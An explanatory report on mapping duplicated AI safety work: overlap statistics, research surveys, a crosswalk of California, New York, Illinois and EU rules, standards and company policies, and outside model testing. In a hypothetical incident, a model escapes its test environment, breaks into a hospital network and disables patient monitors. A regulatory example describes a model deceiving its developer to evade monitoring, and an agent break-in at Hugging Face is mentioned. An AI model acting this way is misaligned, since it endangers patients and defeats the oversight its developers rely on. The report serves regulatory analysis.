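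- The Education Department and the National Science Foundation each funded education research, but the foundation's programme was about gender in science and engineering, while the department's covered a much broader set of subjects.
- Three NASA forums supported educators in different sciences: one in the study of the Sun and its effects, one in planetary science and one in earth science.

The only exact duplicate was therefore a single activity listed more than once. A joint activity needs one record that names all its partners.

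The committee concluded that none of the 252 investments duplicated another. This goes further than its evidence, because it had screened only 139 of them and described its check of the last five matches as "cursory". Its members also came from the agencies that ran the programmes. The result is still a useful warning about short forms, because two records can match on four fields and describe different work.

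Missing answers led two methods to conflicting results. Three of the seven matching investments had no answer about their audience. One method grouped them as identical, while another, which required at least one shared answer in every field, classed them as overlapping with nothing. Ten investments did not count as overlapping because "other" was the only answer given in at least one field.

The amount of overlap also depends on where the analyst sets the threshold. GAO and the committee both counted two programmes as overlapping if they shared at least one answer on each of four similar fields. By that measure, 83 percent of GAO's programmes and 93 percent of the committee's sample overlapped with at least one other. GAO called the result a "complicated patchwork", but the committee reported "very little overlap" because it gave more weight to a stricter search. That search looked for sets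 of five or more investments with at least 75 percent of their answers in common. It found nine, eight of which drew on the same 11 investments.

Almost any two hacking tests would count as overlapping under the loose measure. It makes more sense to rank pairs by how many fields they share and have people read the full records of the highest-ranked pairs.

The same records can reveal gaps if the analyst compares two fields at a time. Searching every combination of answers doesn't help, because almost all of them are empty. The committee calculated that 14 of its questions allowed about 5 × 10³⁶ sets of answers, of which its investments used 137. It then switched to two-field tables, such as audience by subject, in which an empty cell might indicate a real gap. For AI safety, a table of risks by developers would be a good place to start.

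### Checking that two people would sort the records alike

Deciding whether two activities overlap takes judgement. To find out how much the answer depends on who is judging, two people can code the same sample without seeing each other's decisions. Their raw rate of agreement is misleading, because they would agree on some pairs even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

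kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label half the pairs "overlap" and half "no overlap". By chance they would agree half the time. If they agree on 80 percent of the pairs, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. They achieved 60 percent of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

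Correcting for chance agreement matters most when overlap is rare. If two coders each mark ten pairs out of 100 as overlapping, but choose entirely different pairs, they still agree on 80 of the 100, all of them "no overlap". Because both say "no overlap" so often, they would be expected to agree on 82 percent of pairs by chance, and kappa is about −0.11. Reporting only "80 percent agreement" would hide the fact that the coders didn't agree on a single case of overlap.

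In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score papers on AI safety and AI ethics for how closely each one engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. They then scored a sample of 272 papers themselves. Agreement between their scores and the model's, measured by kappa, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62.

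The later figures show only that the authors could accept most of the model's scores after seeing its arguments. An inventory team needs to know whether people working alone would have reached the same scores. The team should publish the kappa calculated before any discussion, then use the disagreements to improve its definitions and test the revised definitions on new records.

### What published maps of safety research have found

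Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) wrote *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* to help funders avoid repeating the companies' work. They found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included papers that appeared on one of the companies' websites or whose first author worked at one. They read the titles and abstracts, put each paper in the single best-fitting category, and checked their choices with a language model.

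The papers covered nine approaches. Work on human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, made up 39 percent. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, made up 24 percent, followed by robustness to unusual inputs at 13 percent and safety evaluations at 11 percent. The researchers knew of two further approaches from elsewhere, multi-agent safety (which concerns AI systems that interact with each other) and the control of models that a developer can't trust, but found no company papers on either.

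Those numbers describe the field as of mid-2024, and at least one of the empty categories has since attracted a good deal of work. The safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected up to July 2025 include studies of how to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which is one way to watch a model that might be untrustworthy. METR's 2026 study of misaligned agents and Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI concern the same risk. A funder still relying on the 2024 table could easily pay for work that is no longer neglected.

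Progress in multi-agent safety is less clear. Delaney and colleagues predicted it might be slow without money or effort from outside the companies. Some researchers have since studied collusion between agents, but the outside examinations of late 2026 may still not have adequately covered large groups of agents.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered more companies and years than the earlier review, and included research on products already in use. The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated between January 2020 and March 2025, and used OpenAI's o3-mini model to pick out 1,178 about safety and reliability. Companies accounted for 383 of these, compared with 80 in the earlier review.

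That last difference let Strauss and colleagues find a gap that the 2024 review could not have found, because the review covered only how companies develop models. They found that company research was increasingly about training and testing models before release. They searched titles and abstracts for subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and copyright, and found them in only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, since a keyword search misses papers that use other words and the dataset lacked 92 abstracts.

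The study divides credit for a joint paper by its authors' affiliations. If two of a paper's four authors are from OpenAI, the company gets half a paper. This prevents one collaboration from counting as a full paper for every partner, and it reduced the sample by around two-fifths. An inventory could divide joint evaluations the same way when adding up effort, provided it keeps a single record for each.

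The two maps aren't independent, because Strauss and colleagues took some of their Anthropic and OpenAI papers from Delaney and colleagues' dataset. If the maps agree about what those two companies publish, that is less reassuring than if the researchers had searched separately.

#### Different words for the same work

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh designed their comparison of AI safety and AI ethics to find related work regardless of how it was labeled. They collected 1,780 safety papers, largely from peer-reviewed work and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers, and 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. One author coded every paper twice, first with the categories of the paper's own field and then with the combined categories of both. An ethics paper that fit a safety category suggested a problem that the fields might share.

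Research on AI ethics and AI safety overlaps in several areas. For example, both fields study how to explain what a model does. Ethics researchers often ask whether an explanation helps a person challenge an automated decision, while safety researchers more often want to monitor or control the model. An analyst who searched only for "mechanistic interpretability" would miss much of the related work on "explainable AI". Both fields also worry about unreliable benchmarks, poor information on training data, and malicious use.

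The same word can also describe different work. In the ethics papers, "governance" is mainly about liability and accountability, while in the safety papers it is more about keeping systems technically reliable. The four "alignment" agreements that OpenAI signed with outside evaluators are a similar case. This is why entries in the template's activity field use plain verbs. Keeping each body's own label as well helps people find the record under the name they know.

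About 95 percent of the ethics and safety papers made no serious attempt to engage with the other field, and 75 percent of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this separation can lead one field to rediscover the other's ideas. The figures make this plausible but don't measure how often it happens, because fields that ignore each other may be asking different questions. The main categories also depend on one coder's judgement, so there is no kappa score for agreement between coders.

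### Missing work and old entries

All three maps count papers, so none shows how much money or staff time goes into a subject. They also miss research that companies don't publish. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons a company might not publish: a safety technique may also improve a product, a published defence may help attackers, or the staff may not want to write a paper. Publishing interpretability research carries less risk than publishing some work on attacks against models, so the gap between interpretability's 24 percent share and robustness's 13 percent may exaggerate the difference in effort.

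To allow for unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues considered what each company stood to gain in reputation, regulatory compliance and product quality from each kind of research. This can help the team guess where such work is likely, but the inventory shouldn't list guesses as known activities. The team could instead ask developers whether they do any work in a category, without asking for the results.

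An inventory can also miss public work. An earlier version of the 2024 review left out some relevant papers because of faults in the researchers' code. The researchers published a correction, explained the faults and kept the old version available. They had also released their code and list of papers, which lets others check for such mistakes. An inventory team should likewise publish its search terms and its reasons for excluding work.

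Even a complete list goes out of date. GAO's *Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics Education* (2018), a follow-up to the 2012 count, found that the number of STEM programmes had fallen from 209 to 163 by fiscal year 2016. Agencies had merged some, closed others and created new ones, while total funding stayed fairly stable. AI safety work can change faster. In 2026, CAISI got a new name and OpenAI took on four evaluators in a month.

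The US government has struggled for years to keep a list of all its programmes. Agencies identify their own programmes for the federal inventory, and GAO notes that the word "program" has no standard meaning. In October 2014, GAO reported that inconsistent definitions and information made the inventories less useful. In March 2026, it was still finding inactive programmes in the list.

No legislature can order every AI company, institute and standards body to fill in the same form, so an inventory of their work should start with a narrow scope. A list of hacking tests on the newest models is more likely to stay accurate than a catalogue of all AI safety work. Quarterly updates are a sensible minimum for tests of frontier models, with an extra check whenever a developer releases a new model. GAO wants quarterly updates for the Department of Homeland Security's research list too.

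## Comparing laws, standards and company safety policies

Organisations do much of the work listed in an inventory because a law, standard or company policy requires it. A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one of these documents to those of another. Developers can use it to find requirements they could meet with the same piece of work, and regulators can use it to see what information other officials already receive.

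Four legal texts matter most to the biggest developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The fourth is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. The Code is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the Code's signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it must find another way to show the European authorities that it complies with the Act. A crosswalk made for OpenAI would therefore be partly wrong for Meta.

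### Splitting each text into duties

One clause can contain several duties. The audit subsection of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, contains at least seven:

- The developer hires an independent auditor every year.
- The developer gives the auditor the materials it needs, including unredacted documents.
- The auditor writes a report with specified contents.
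- The developer keeps an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.
- The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.
- The developer sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General.
- The developer lets those two offices see the report on request, with permitted redactions.

An analyst who entered all this as "annual audit" would miss that one of the duties falls on the auditor.

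For each duty, the analyst records who must act, what triggers the duty, what they must produce, the deadline, and the recipient. The entries below cover ordinary incident reports. The New York column comes from the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), and the California column comes from the clause that Kodama and Chen quote.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
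| Who must act | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer |
| Trigger | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | The developer discovers a critical safety incident |
| Product | A report | A report |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Recipient | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Office of Emergency Services |

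The analyst then gives each pair of duties one of four marks:

- **Same:** work that meets one duty also meets the other, though the developer may have to send it to a second office.
- **Partly same:** the work meets only some of the other duty, or meets it in only one direction.
- **Conflicting:** no course of action can meet both.
- **Unmatched:** the other text has no such duty.

The two reporting duties above are partly the same. A report that meets New York's deadline also meets California's, but one written on the fifteenth day is too late for New York. Besides marking the duties "partly same", the analyst should note which is stricter, so that readers can see that a company can use one deadline for both.

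A company can comply with two laws that set different deadlines by meeting the shorter one, but it couldn't comply with both if one required it to publish something that the other made secret. New York and Illinois both reduce that risk by letting developers redact published documents to comply with federal or state law. Neither mentions foreign law, so a developer redacting to comply with a European secrecy rule would have to rely on another ground, such as trade secrets or public safety.

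#### Working from the current text

Published comparisons are a quick way to start, but they contain significant mistakes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, gives Illinois's usual deadline for incident reports as 15 days, but the Illinois Act sets it at 72 hours. A company that relied on the study could report 12 days late. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* includes "loss of property" in California's definition of a reportable loss of control and calls New York's definition identical, but New York's text covers only death and bodily injury.

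New York's law is especially easy to get wrong because the legislature amended it after the governor first signed it in December 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), updated in August, still describes the amendments as moving through the legislature, although its comparison correctly uses the amended terms.

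The text could soon change again, because the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the new office consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. Each row of a crosswalk therefore needs the section number, the version and the date someone last checked it.

### What the four texts require

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code |
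|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | At least 10²⁵ operations |
| Extra duties for large developers | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | No such revenue test |
| Framework | Published, on ten topics | Same topics, "in detail" | Same topics as California | Framework for the AI Office, with a summary published where necessary |
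| Outside check | Developer describes its use of third parties | Same | Same, plus a yearly compliance audit | Independent evaluation of the model, with exceptions |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm |

#### Risks

The three states define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. A model must be likely enough to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, that the risk is foreseeable and material. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

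- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The Code lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The state laws have no counterpart to harmful manipulation and a poor match for cyber offence, but they appear to match the other two. The state definitions cover cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directed each step with a model's skilled help would probably fall outside that part of the definition, even if it caused billions of dollars in damage. The Code's category has no such limit, so UK AISI's tests of whether a model could help criminals break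 into networks are easier to connect to the European duty than to the American ones.

#### Frameworks and transparency reports

A frontier AI framework is a document that explains how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists ten topics for these frameworks, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the use of third parties and risks from the company's internal use of its models. California and Illinois list the same ten topics.

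New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic on the list, while the other two states require it to describe how it "approaches" each one. Gluck thinks the change of verb may have no practical effect, but Kodama and Chen read the New York law as requiring more detail. A company could avoid the question by writing one document to New York's standard and publishing it on its website for all three states.

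All three states require a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model, with the same seven basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework. Illinois also requires those summaries in a machine-readable format, but one web page could still satisfy all three laws.

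Repeated work is more likely when each state has its own recipient. Every three months, large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's office and Illinois's emergency agency. The default schedule means 12 submissions a year. All three laws permit another reasonable schedule, though New York's office must agree to it, so a company could align the dates and send the same summary to all three recipients.

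New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires each company to file a statement of its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and to renew it every two years. Illinois requires the same information every year, while California has no equivalent requirement.

#### Audits and model evaluations

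"Third-party review" is the label most likely to mislead someone searching for duplication. The Illinois law requires an audit of a company's compliance with its framework and transparency duties, although Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as the first in any state to require independent audits of frontier models. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. An auditor could probably do all of this without testing a model.

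The Code requires independent outside evaluators to test the model itself. It recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access before release, and they may need a version with few safeguards. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. CSIS notes another exception for developers that can't find suitable experts.

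An auditor in Illinois might correctly find that a company followed its testing procedure exactly, while an evaluator in Europe correctly finds that the model is dangerous. The crosswalk should therefore mark the audit and evaluation duties as unmatched, even though a company might budget for both as external assurance.

### One incident under four sets of rules

Suppose a company called Larkspur has signed the Code, earns more than $500 million a year and sells a frontier model in the EU and all three states. Its engineers also use the model to maintain servers. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, they discover that the model has left its test environment, broken into the network of a hospital in Dublin and switched off the monitors on one ward. A patient has been injured. The model is still running on a rented server, and the engineers can't yet stop it.

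In all three states, this is a critical safety incident because the developer lost control of a frontier model and somebody was hurt. The state reporting clauses don't require the injury to happen in the state. Under the Code, it is a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from 9 a.m. on 1 March, Larkspur has these deadlines:

| Rule | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| State rules on imminent danger | 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
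| New York, 72 hours | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, 72 hours | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March | Emergency agency and Attorney General |
| EU Code, five days | Saturday 6 March | European AI Office |
| California, 15 days | Tuesday 16 March | Office of Emergency Services |

The first row covers three legal duties. Each state gives a developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority about an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and which authority is suitable depends on the circumstances. One call to the Irish police might satisfy all three duties. Ordinary reports have named recipients, so Larkspur still has to file those separately.

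The European deadline could also be earlier than the table suggests. If the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, Larkspur would have two days, until 3 March, and might not know by then whether the hospital could restore its systems. Europe has the shorter deadline for this kind of incident, although CSIS concludes that developers have longer to report in the EU than under most of the American bills.

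If Larkspur's investigators don't confirm until Friday 5 March that the model caused the injury, the New York and Illinois deadlines stay the same, provided the company already had enough evidence on Monday for a reasonable belief. In California, the company might argue that it only "discovered" the incident on Friday, which would move the deadline to 20 March. A crosswalk that recorded the number of days but not the event that starts the count would not show this difference.

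If the patient dies on 8 March, the Code's ten-day limit for deaths gives Larkspur until 18 March to report it. New York and Illinois permit an amended report but don't require one. Under the European process, according to Kodama and Chen, a signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. If Larkspur files its first report on 6 March, the next is due by 3 April.

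A large frontier developer that misses a deadline could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents in all three states, but the penalty clauses name only large developers.

#### Which facts Larkspur supplies more than once

The four fields on California's form come from the legal text that Counsel Stack reproduces. New York and Illinois use the same four. The European column lists the contents that Kodama and Chen summarise, plus the incident date, which the Code also requires.

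| Fact | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What happened | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a chain of events |
| Why the incident qualifies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether it involved internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Root cause | No | No | No | Yes |
| Patterns found by monitoring after release | No | No | No | Yes |
| Corrective measures taken or recommended | No | No | No | Yes |

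Larkspur fills in 17 fields to report seven distinct facts, so ten of the entries are repeats. To compare two forms, an analyst can use this measure:

repetition = fields on both forms ÷ all distinct fields on the two forms

For California and New York, this is 4 ÷ 4, or 100 percent. For California and the EU, it is 2 ÷ 7, or about 29 percent.

The European figure is rough because the full Code divides its contents more finely than the summary does. There are so few fields that leaving out the date on the European side would cut the result from 2 ÷ 7 to 1 ÷ 7, or about 14 percent. In Illinois, the form must have a field for internal use, but the clause on what a developer must disclose lists only the other three facts. If the agency made the fourth field optional, the overlap with New York in required facts could be 75 or 100 percent, depending on how the analyst counted that field.

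The measure also gives every field equal weight, although a date takes a few seconds to copy and a root-cause analysis might occupy several engineers for weeks. Larkspur's ten repeated entries mostly involve copying. Having lawyers check four sets of rules during an emergency is probably a larger burden, but the measure doesn't count it.

#### Matching forms with different triggers

Two forms can match closely even though a company must fill them in for different events. The table applies the definitions to four simple cases in which no other facts would trigger a report.

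| Event | Three states | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes its developer's control and causes one death | Report | Report |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No report | Report |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which materially increases catastrophic risk, but causes no harm | Report | No matching category |
| A model causes serious environmental damage worth less than $1 billion | No report | Report |

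Only the first event triggers reports everywhere. The state laws count theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. But they cover certain kinds of deception before any harm occurs, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. The European categories that Kodama and Chen list all require harm or a security breach.

Dropping the American report because the European form already asks for more information would therefore leave the third event unreported, and dropping the European report would leave the second and fourth unreported. If a break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face hurt nobody and caused limited damage, the states would require a report only if the agents had also deceived their developer as the definition describes.

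When an event does trigger every report, the public figures could overstate the number of incidents. Each of the three states will publish anonymised, aggregated information about the reports it reviews, so Larkspur's accident could appear in all three annual reports, and a reader who added the totals would count it three times. The states could prevent this by giving each incident a shared reference number. New York's office may pass reports to other government bodies, but it doesn't have to.

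The state forms match, but their recipients have different responsibilities, so under GAO's definitions the reporting is closer to overlap than duplication. Whether one report could serve all the recipients also depends on their powers. All three laws already accept compliance with certain equivalent federal rules.

### Standards and the committees that write them

The state laws each require a large developer to describe how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice, but they don't specify which ones. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. Two companies could comply by following different standards, or by explaining the same one in ways that are hard to compare.

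Three sets of standards are obvious candidates for a crosswalk. NIST, the US measurement laboratory, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, also published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. European committees are writing the third set to support the AI Act.

| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | European standards for the AI Act |
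|---|---|---|---|
| Who follows it | Any organisation that chooses to | Any organisation that chooses to | Mainly providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk |
| What it covers | Governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risks | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessment, internal audit and improvement | The Act's requirements on subjects such as data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity |
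| Formal result | None | A certificate, if an outside body confirms conformity | A legal presumption of conformity, once the European Commission formally cites the standard |

Laws, standards and company safety policies all cover risk assessment, so a search by subject would group them together. But an ISO certificate shows that a company has a system for assessing risks, while compliance with the AI Act also depends on whether a particular product meets legal requirements. A company can reuse procedures and records across the two assessments, but it can't substitute one assessment for the other.

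NIST publishes crosswalks between its AI Risk Management Framework and other documents, including ISO/IEC 42001. They match passages by subject, so a company doesn't have to search both texts for related material. To find repeated work, an analyst would need to add what triggers the work in each passage, what it produces, when it is due and who receives it, and then mark whether meeting one passage would satisfy the other. Many entries would have no deadline or recipient, because NIST's framework describes outcomes and leaves organisations to decide how to achieve them.

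#### How the committees divide the work

SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), writes international AI standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. The main European committee is JTC 21, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC run jointly. Many national standards bodies send experts to both committees.

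Standards committees avoid some repetition by adopting each other's work. For example, CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI concepts and terminology, as a European standard. The European and international committees now share a basic vocabulary, which makes later crosswalks easier.

In other cases, JTC 21 has written a separate text because the international one doesn't fit European law. For example, it drafted its own quality-management standard, prEN 18286, instead of simply adopting ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in light of its own objectives, whereas the AI Act requires a quality-management system that ensures compliance with the Act, including its protections for health, safety and fundamental rights. The two standards share much ordinary management practice, but adopting the ISO text unchanged would have left some legal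 requirements uncovered.

That explains why both standards exist but doesn't justify every repeated paragraph. A clause-level crosswalk could separate requirements that the AI Act makes necessary from those the committees could have shared. It would also help companies that need both standards, since an auditor could check the common records once.

These standards leave much of the frontier developers' work uncovered. The European set mainly concerns high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, rather than the most capable general-purpose models. The Code supplies the detail for those models. The AI Act lets their developers rely on a European harmonised standard, so a future standard could take over part of the Code's role. If its drafters start with a crosswalk to the Code, they will know which of the Code's requirements they are changing.

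### Company safety policies

Developers had written safety policies of their own before these laws took effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in its December 2025 edition, compares those of 12 companies. The recurring elements are:

- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- security for model weights
- safeguards on deployed models
- conditions for halting deployment or development
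- thorough attempts to bring out a model's full abilities during tests
- a schedule for evaluations
- accountability within the company
- a process for updating the policy

Most of these, including the thresholds, security, safeguards, accountability and updates, have a counterpart among the ten topics in the state laws. The laws require a company to explain in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it widely internally, but not when it would stop developing a model. An analyst should therefore mark the conditions for halting development as unmatched.

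The Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI policies also set thresholds for models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. None of the four legal texts lists automated research as its own category of risk, though such a model might eventually contribute to one of the harms in their definitions. A developer that tested only for the risks listed in the laws could miss an ability that these three companies think important enough to monitor.

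Two policies can share an element and still lead to different decisions. One company might strengthen its safeguards when a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, while another waits until the model can help an expert design a new one. A checklist would mark these policies as the same because both have a "biological capability threshold". The crosswalk should record the exact trigger and the resulting action, as it should for a law.

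The state laws also give these policies legal force. As Kodama and Chen explain, a large developer in California must comply with its own published framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. Two companies subject to the same clause must therefore keep different promises, so an analyst comparing what Californian law requires of them has to include their frameworks in the crosswalk. Legal enforcement also gives companies a reason to write vague promises, which are harder to break.

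Written policies are weak evidence of what companies do. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism. Anyone using policies to build an inventory should record each promised test as planned work until the company or an evaluator confirms it took place.

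### Agreement on the main pillars

CSIS compared nine frameworks as of June 2026: six state bills, including one that California's governor had vetoed; the EU Code; the safety commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul; and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that all nine include four measures for developers: having a safety framework, disclosing it publicly, assessing their models' risks and reducing those risks. Most also include incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, employees who report dangers or violations. RAISE does not protect whistleblowers because legislators removed that protection from the final text.

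CSIS identifies four differences in what the frameworks govern: which companies in the supply chain have duties, how large a model must be, which risks count, and how serious the harm must be. The size threshold alone could greatly change which models are covered. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and about 15 trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those estimates, CSIS concluded that the state thresholds would cover only xAI and OpenAI. Kodama and Chen, however, also name Google and Anthropic among the developers that Californian and European law govern. Outsiders often have to estimate the computing power used to train a model, and the state definitions count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. An analyst should therefore ask the developer before leaving a model out.

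CSIS hopes that a federal law could build on the shared measures, and the four pillars are a reasonable place to look for work that companies could do just once. For example, a common template for frameworks would probably be easier to agree on than a common list of risks. But even if two regulators agree on the pillars, a particular document may not satisfy both. The incident rules for Larkspur all fall under the same heading but differ in their triggers, deadlines and recipients.

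The agreement among the nine frameworks is also not fully independent. CSIS attributes it partly to the same companies, academics and campaign groups taking part in several of the drafting processes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly supported California's earlier bill, SB 1047, and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the Code and the California policy report that followed the bill's veto. Their involvement helped make the texts compatible, but a risk these advisers overlooked could be missing from every text.

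## Finding repeated tests of the same models

A crosswalk can show that two rules call for an outside test of the same model, but not whether two testers ran the same test. To find that out, an analyst has to list the tests and compare five facts about each one:

- the model version, down to the checkpoint, which is a copy that the developer saved at one point in training
- the risk
- the method, including the tasks, tools, instructions and limit on computing
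- the level of access, such as whether the safeguards were on and whether the tester could read the model's reasoning
- the user of the result

Two tests that match on all five are duplicates, and two that match on only some overlap. To find gaps, the analyst rearranges the list into a grid with risks as rows and testers or model versions as columns. An empty cell counts as a gap only after someone confirms that no test took place.

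The analyst has to confirm all five facts to prove duplication, but one confirmed difference rules it out. They can therefore start with the easiest fact to check and often needn't ask about the rest.

The team has to define "same" before it starts. No two testers give a model identical instructions, so the team would never find a duplicate if "same method" required them. It could count two methods as the same if they use the same tasks and tools and neither allows more than twice as much computing as the other. It should also ignore pairs of tests that match only on who uses the results, since OpenAI probably receives the results of almost every pre-release test of its models.

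### Who tests, and on what terms

CAISI tests models under agreements with five developers. UPI's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026) reported on 5 May that CAISI had signed agreements with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind and had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. An analyst can't tell from that total which models or risks the evaluations covered.

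The British total counts models rather than evaluations. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put it at over 30 models since November 2023. CAISI may have run several evaluations on one model, so the two totals don't show which institute has done more.

UK AISI works with developers voluntarily, before and after release. According to Mondaq, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to give the institute a statutory basis. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the institute chose its subjects partly to avoid duplicating work done elsewhere. It can avoid duplication only to the extent that other testers tell it what they are working on.

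Ministers are selective about what they disclose. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had received the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta models before release, and the minister replied that the government gives no running commentary on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But in June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had received two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A list built from such statements would probably include more cases where developers gave access than cases where they refused it.

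The EU AI Office is the only one of the three with a legal right to access models. Under the AI Act, it can test a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access. These powers don't show that the Office has tested any models, so the analyst should leave its results blank until it confirms that it has some.

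In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 led to a voluntary testing framework, which the White House settled by August. The text was still secret in September, so outsiders couldn't check whether the framework would repeat work that CAISI already did. "Voluntary" may also understate the pressure on developers. The government restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June, and the company offered it wider early access to end the dispute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

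More testers were arriving by the end of the year, under OpenAI's four agreements, METR's arrangement with Anthropic and the White House accord.

### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, and covers both internal and outside tests. The table also draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. "Ask" marks a fact that the analyst should get from the tester or OpenAI. Prompt injection is an attack in which text hidden in a web page or file redirects an AI agent.

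| Tester | Version | Risk | Method | Access | User of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ask | Hacking ability | Writing attacks for known software flaws | Developer's own | OpenAI |
| Irregular | Ask | Hacking ability | Real software and devices, multi-stage scenarios, short tasks | Ask | OpenAI, the public |
| OpenAI | Ask | Attacks outside the assigned target | Decoys placed beside very hard hacking tasks | Cyber safeguards off | OpenAI |
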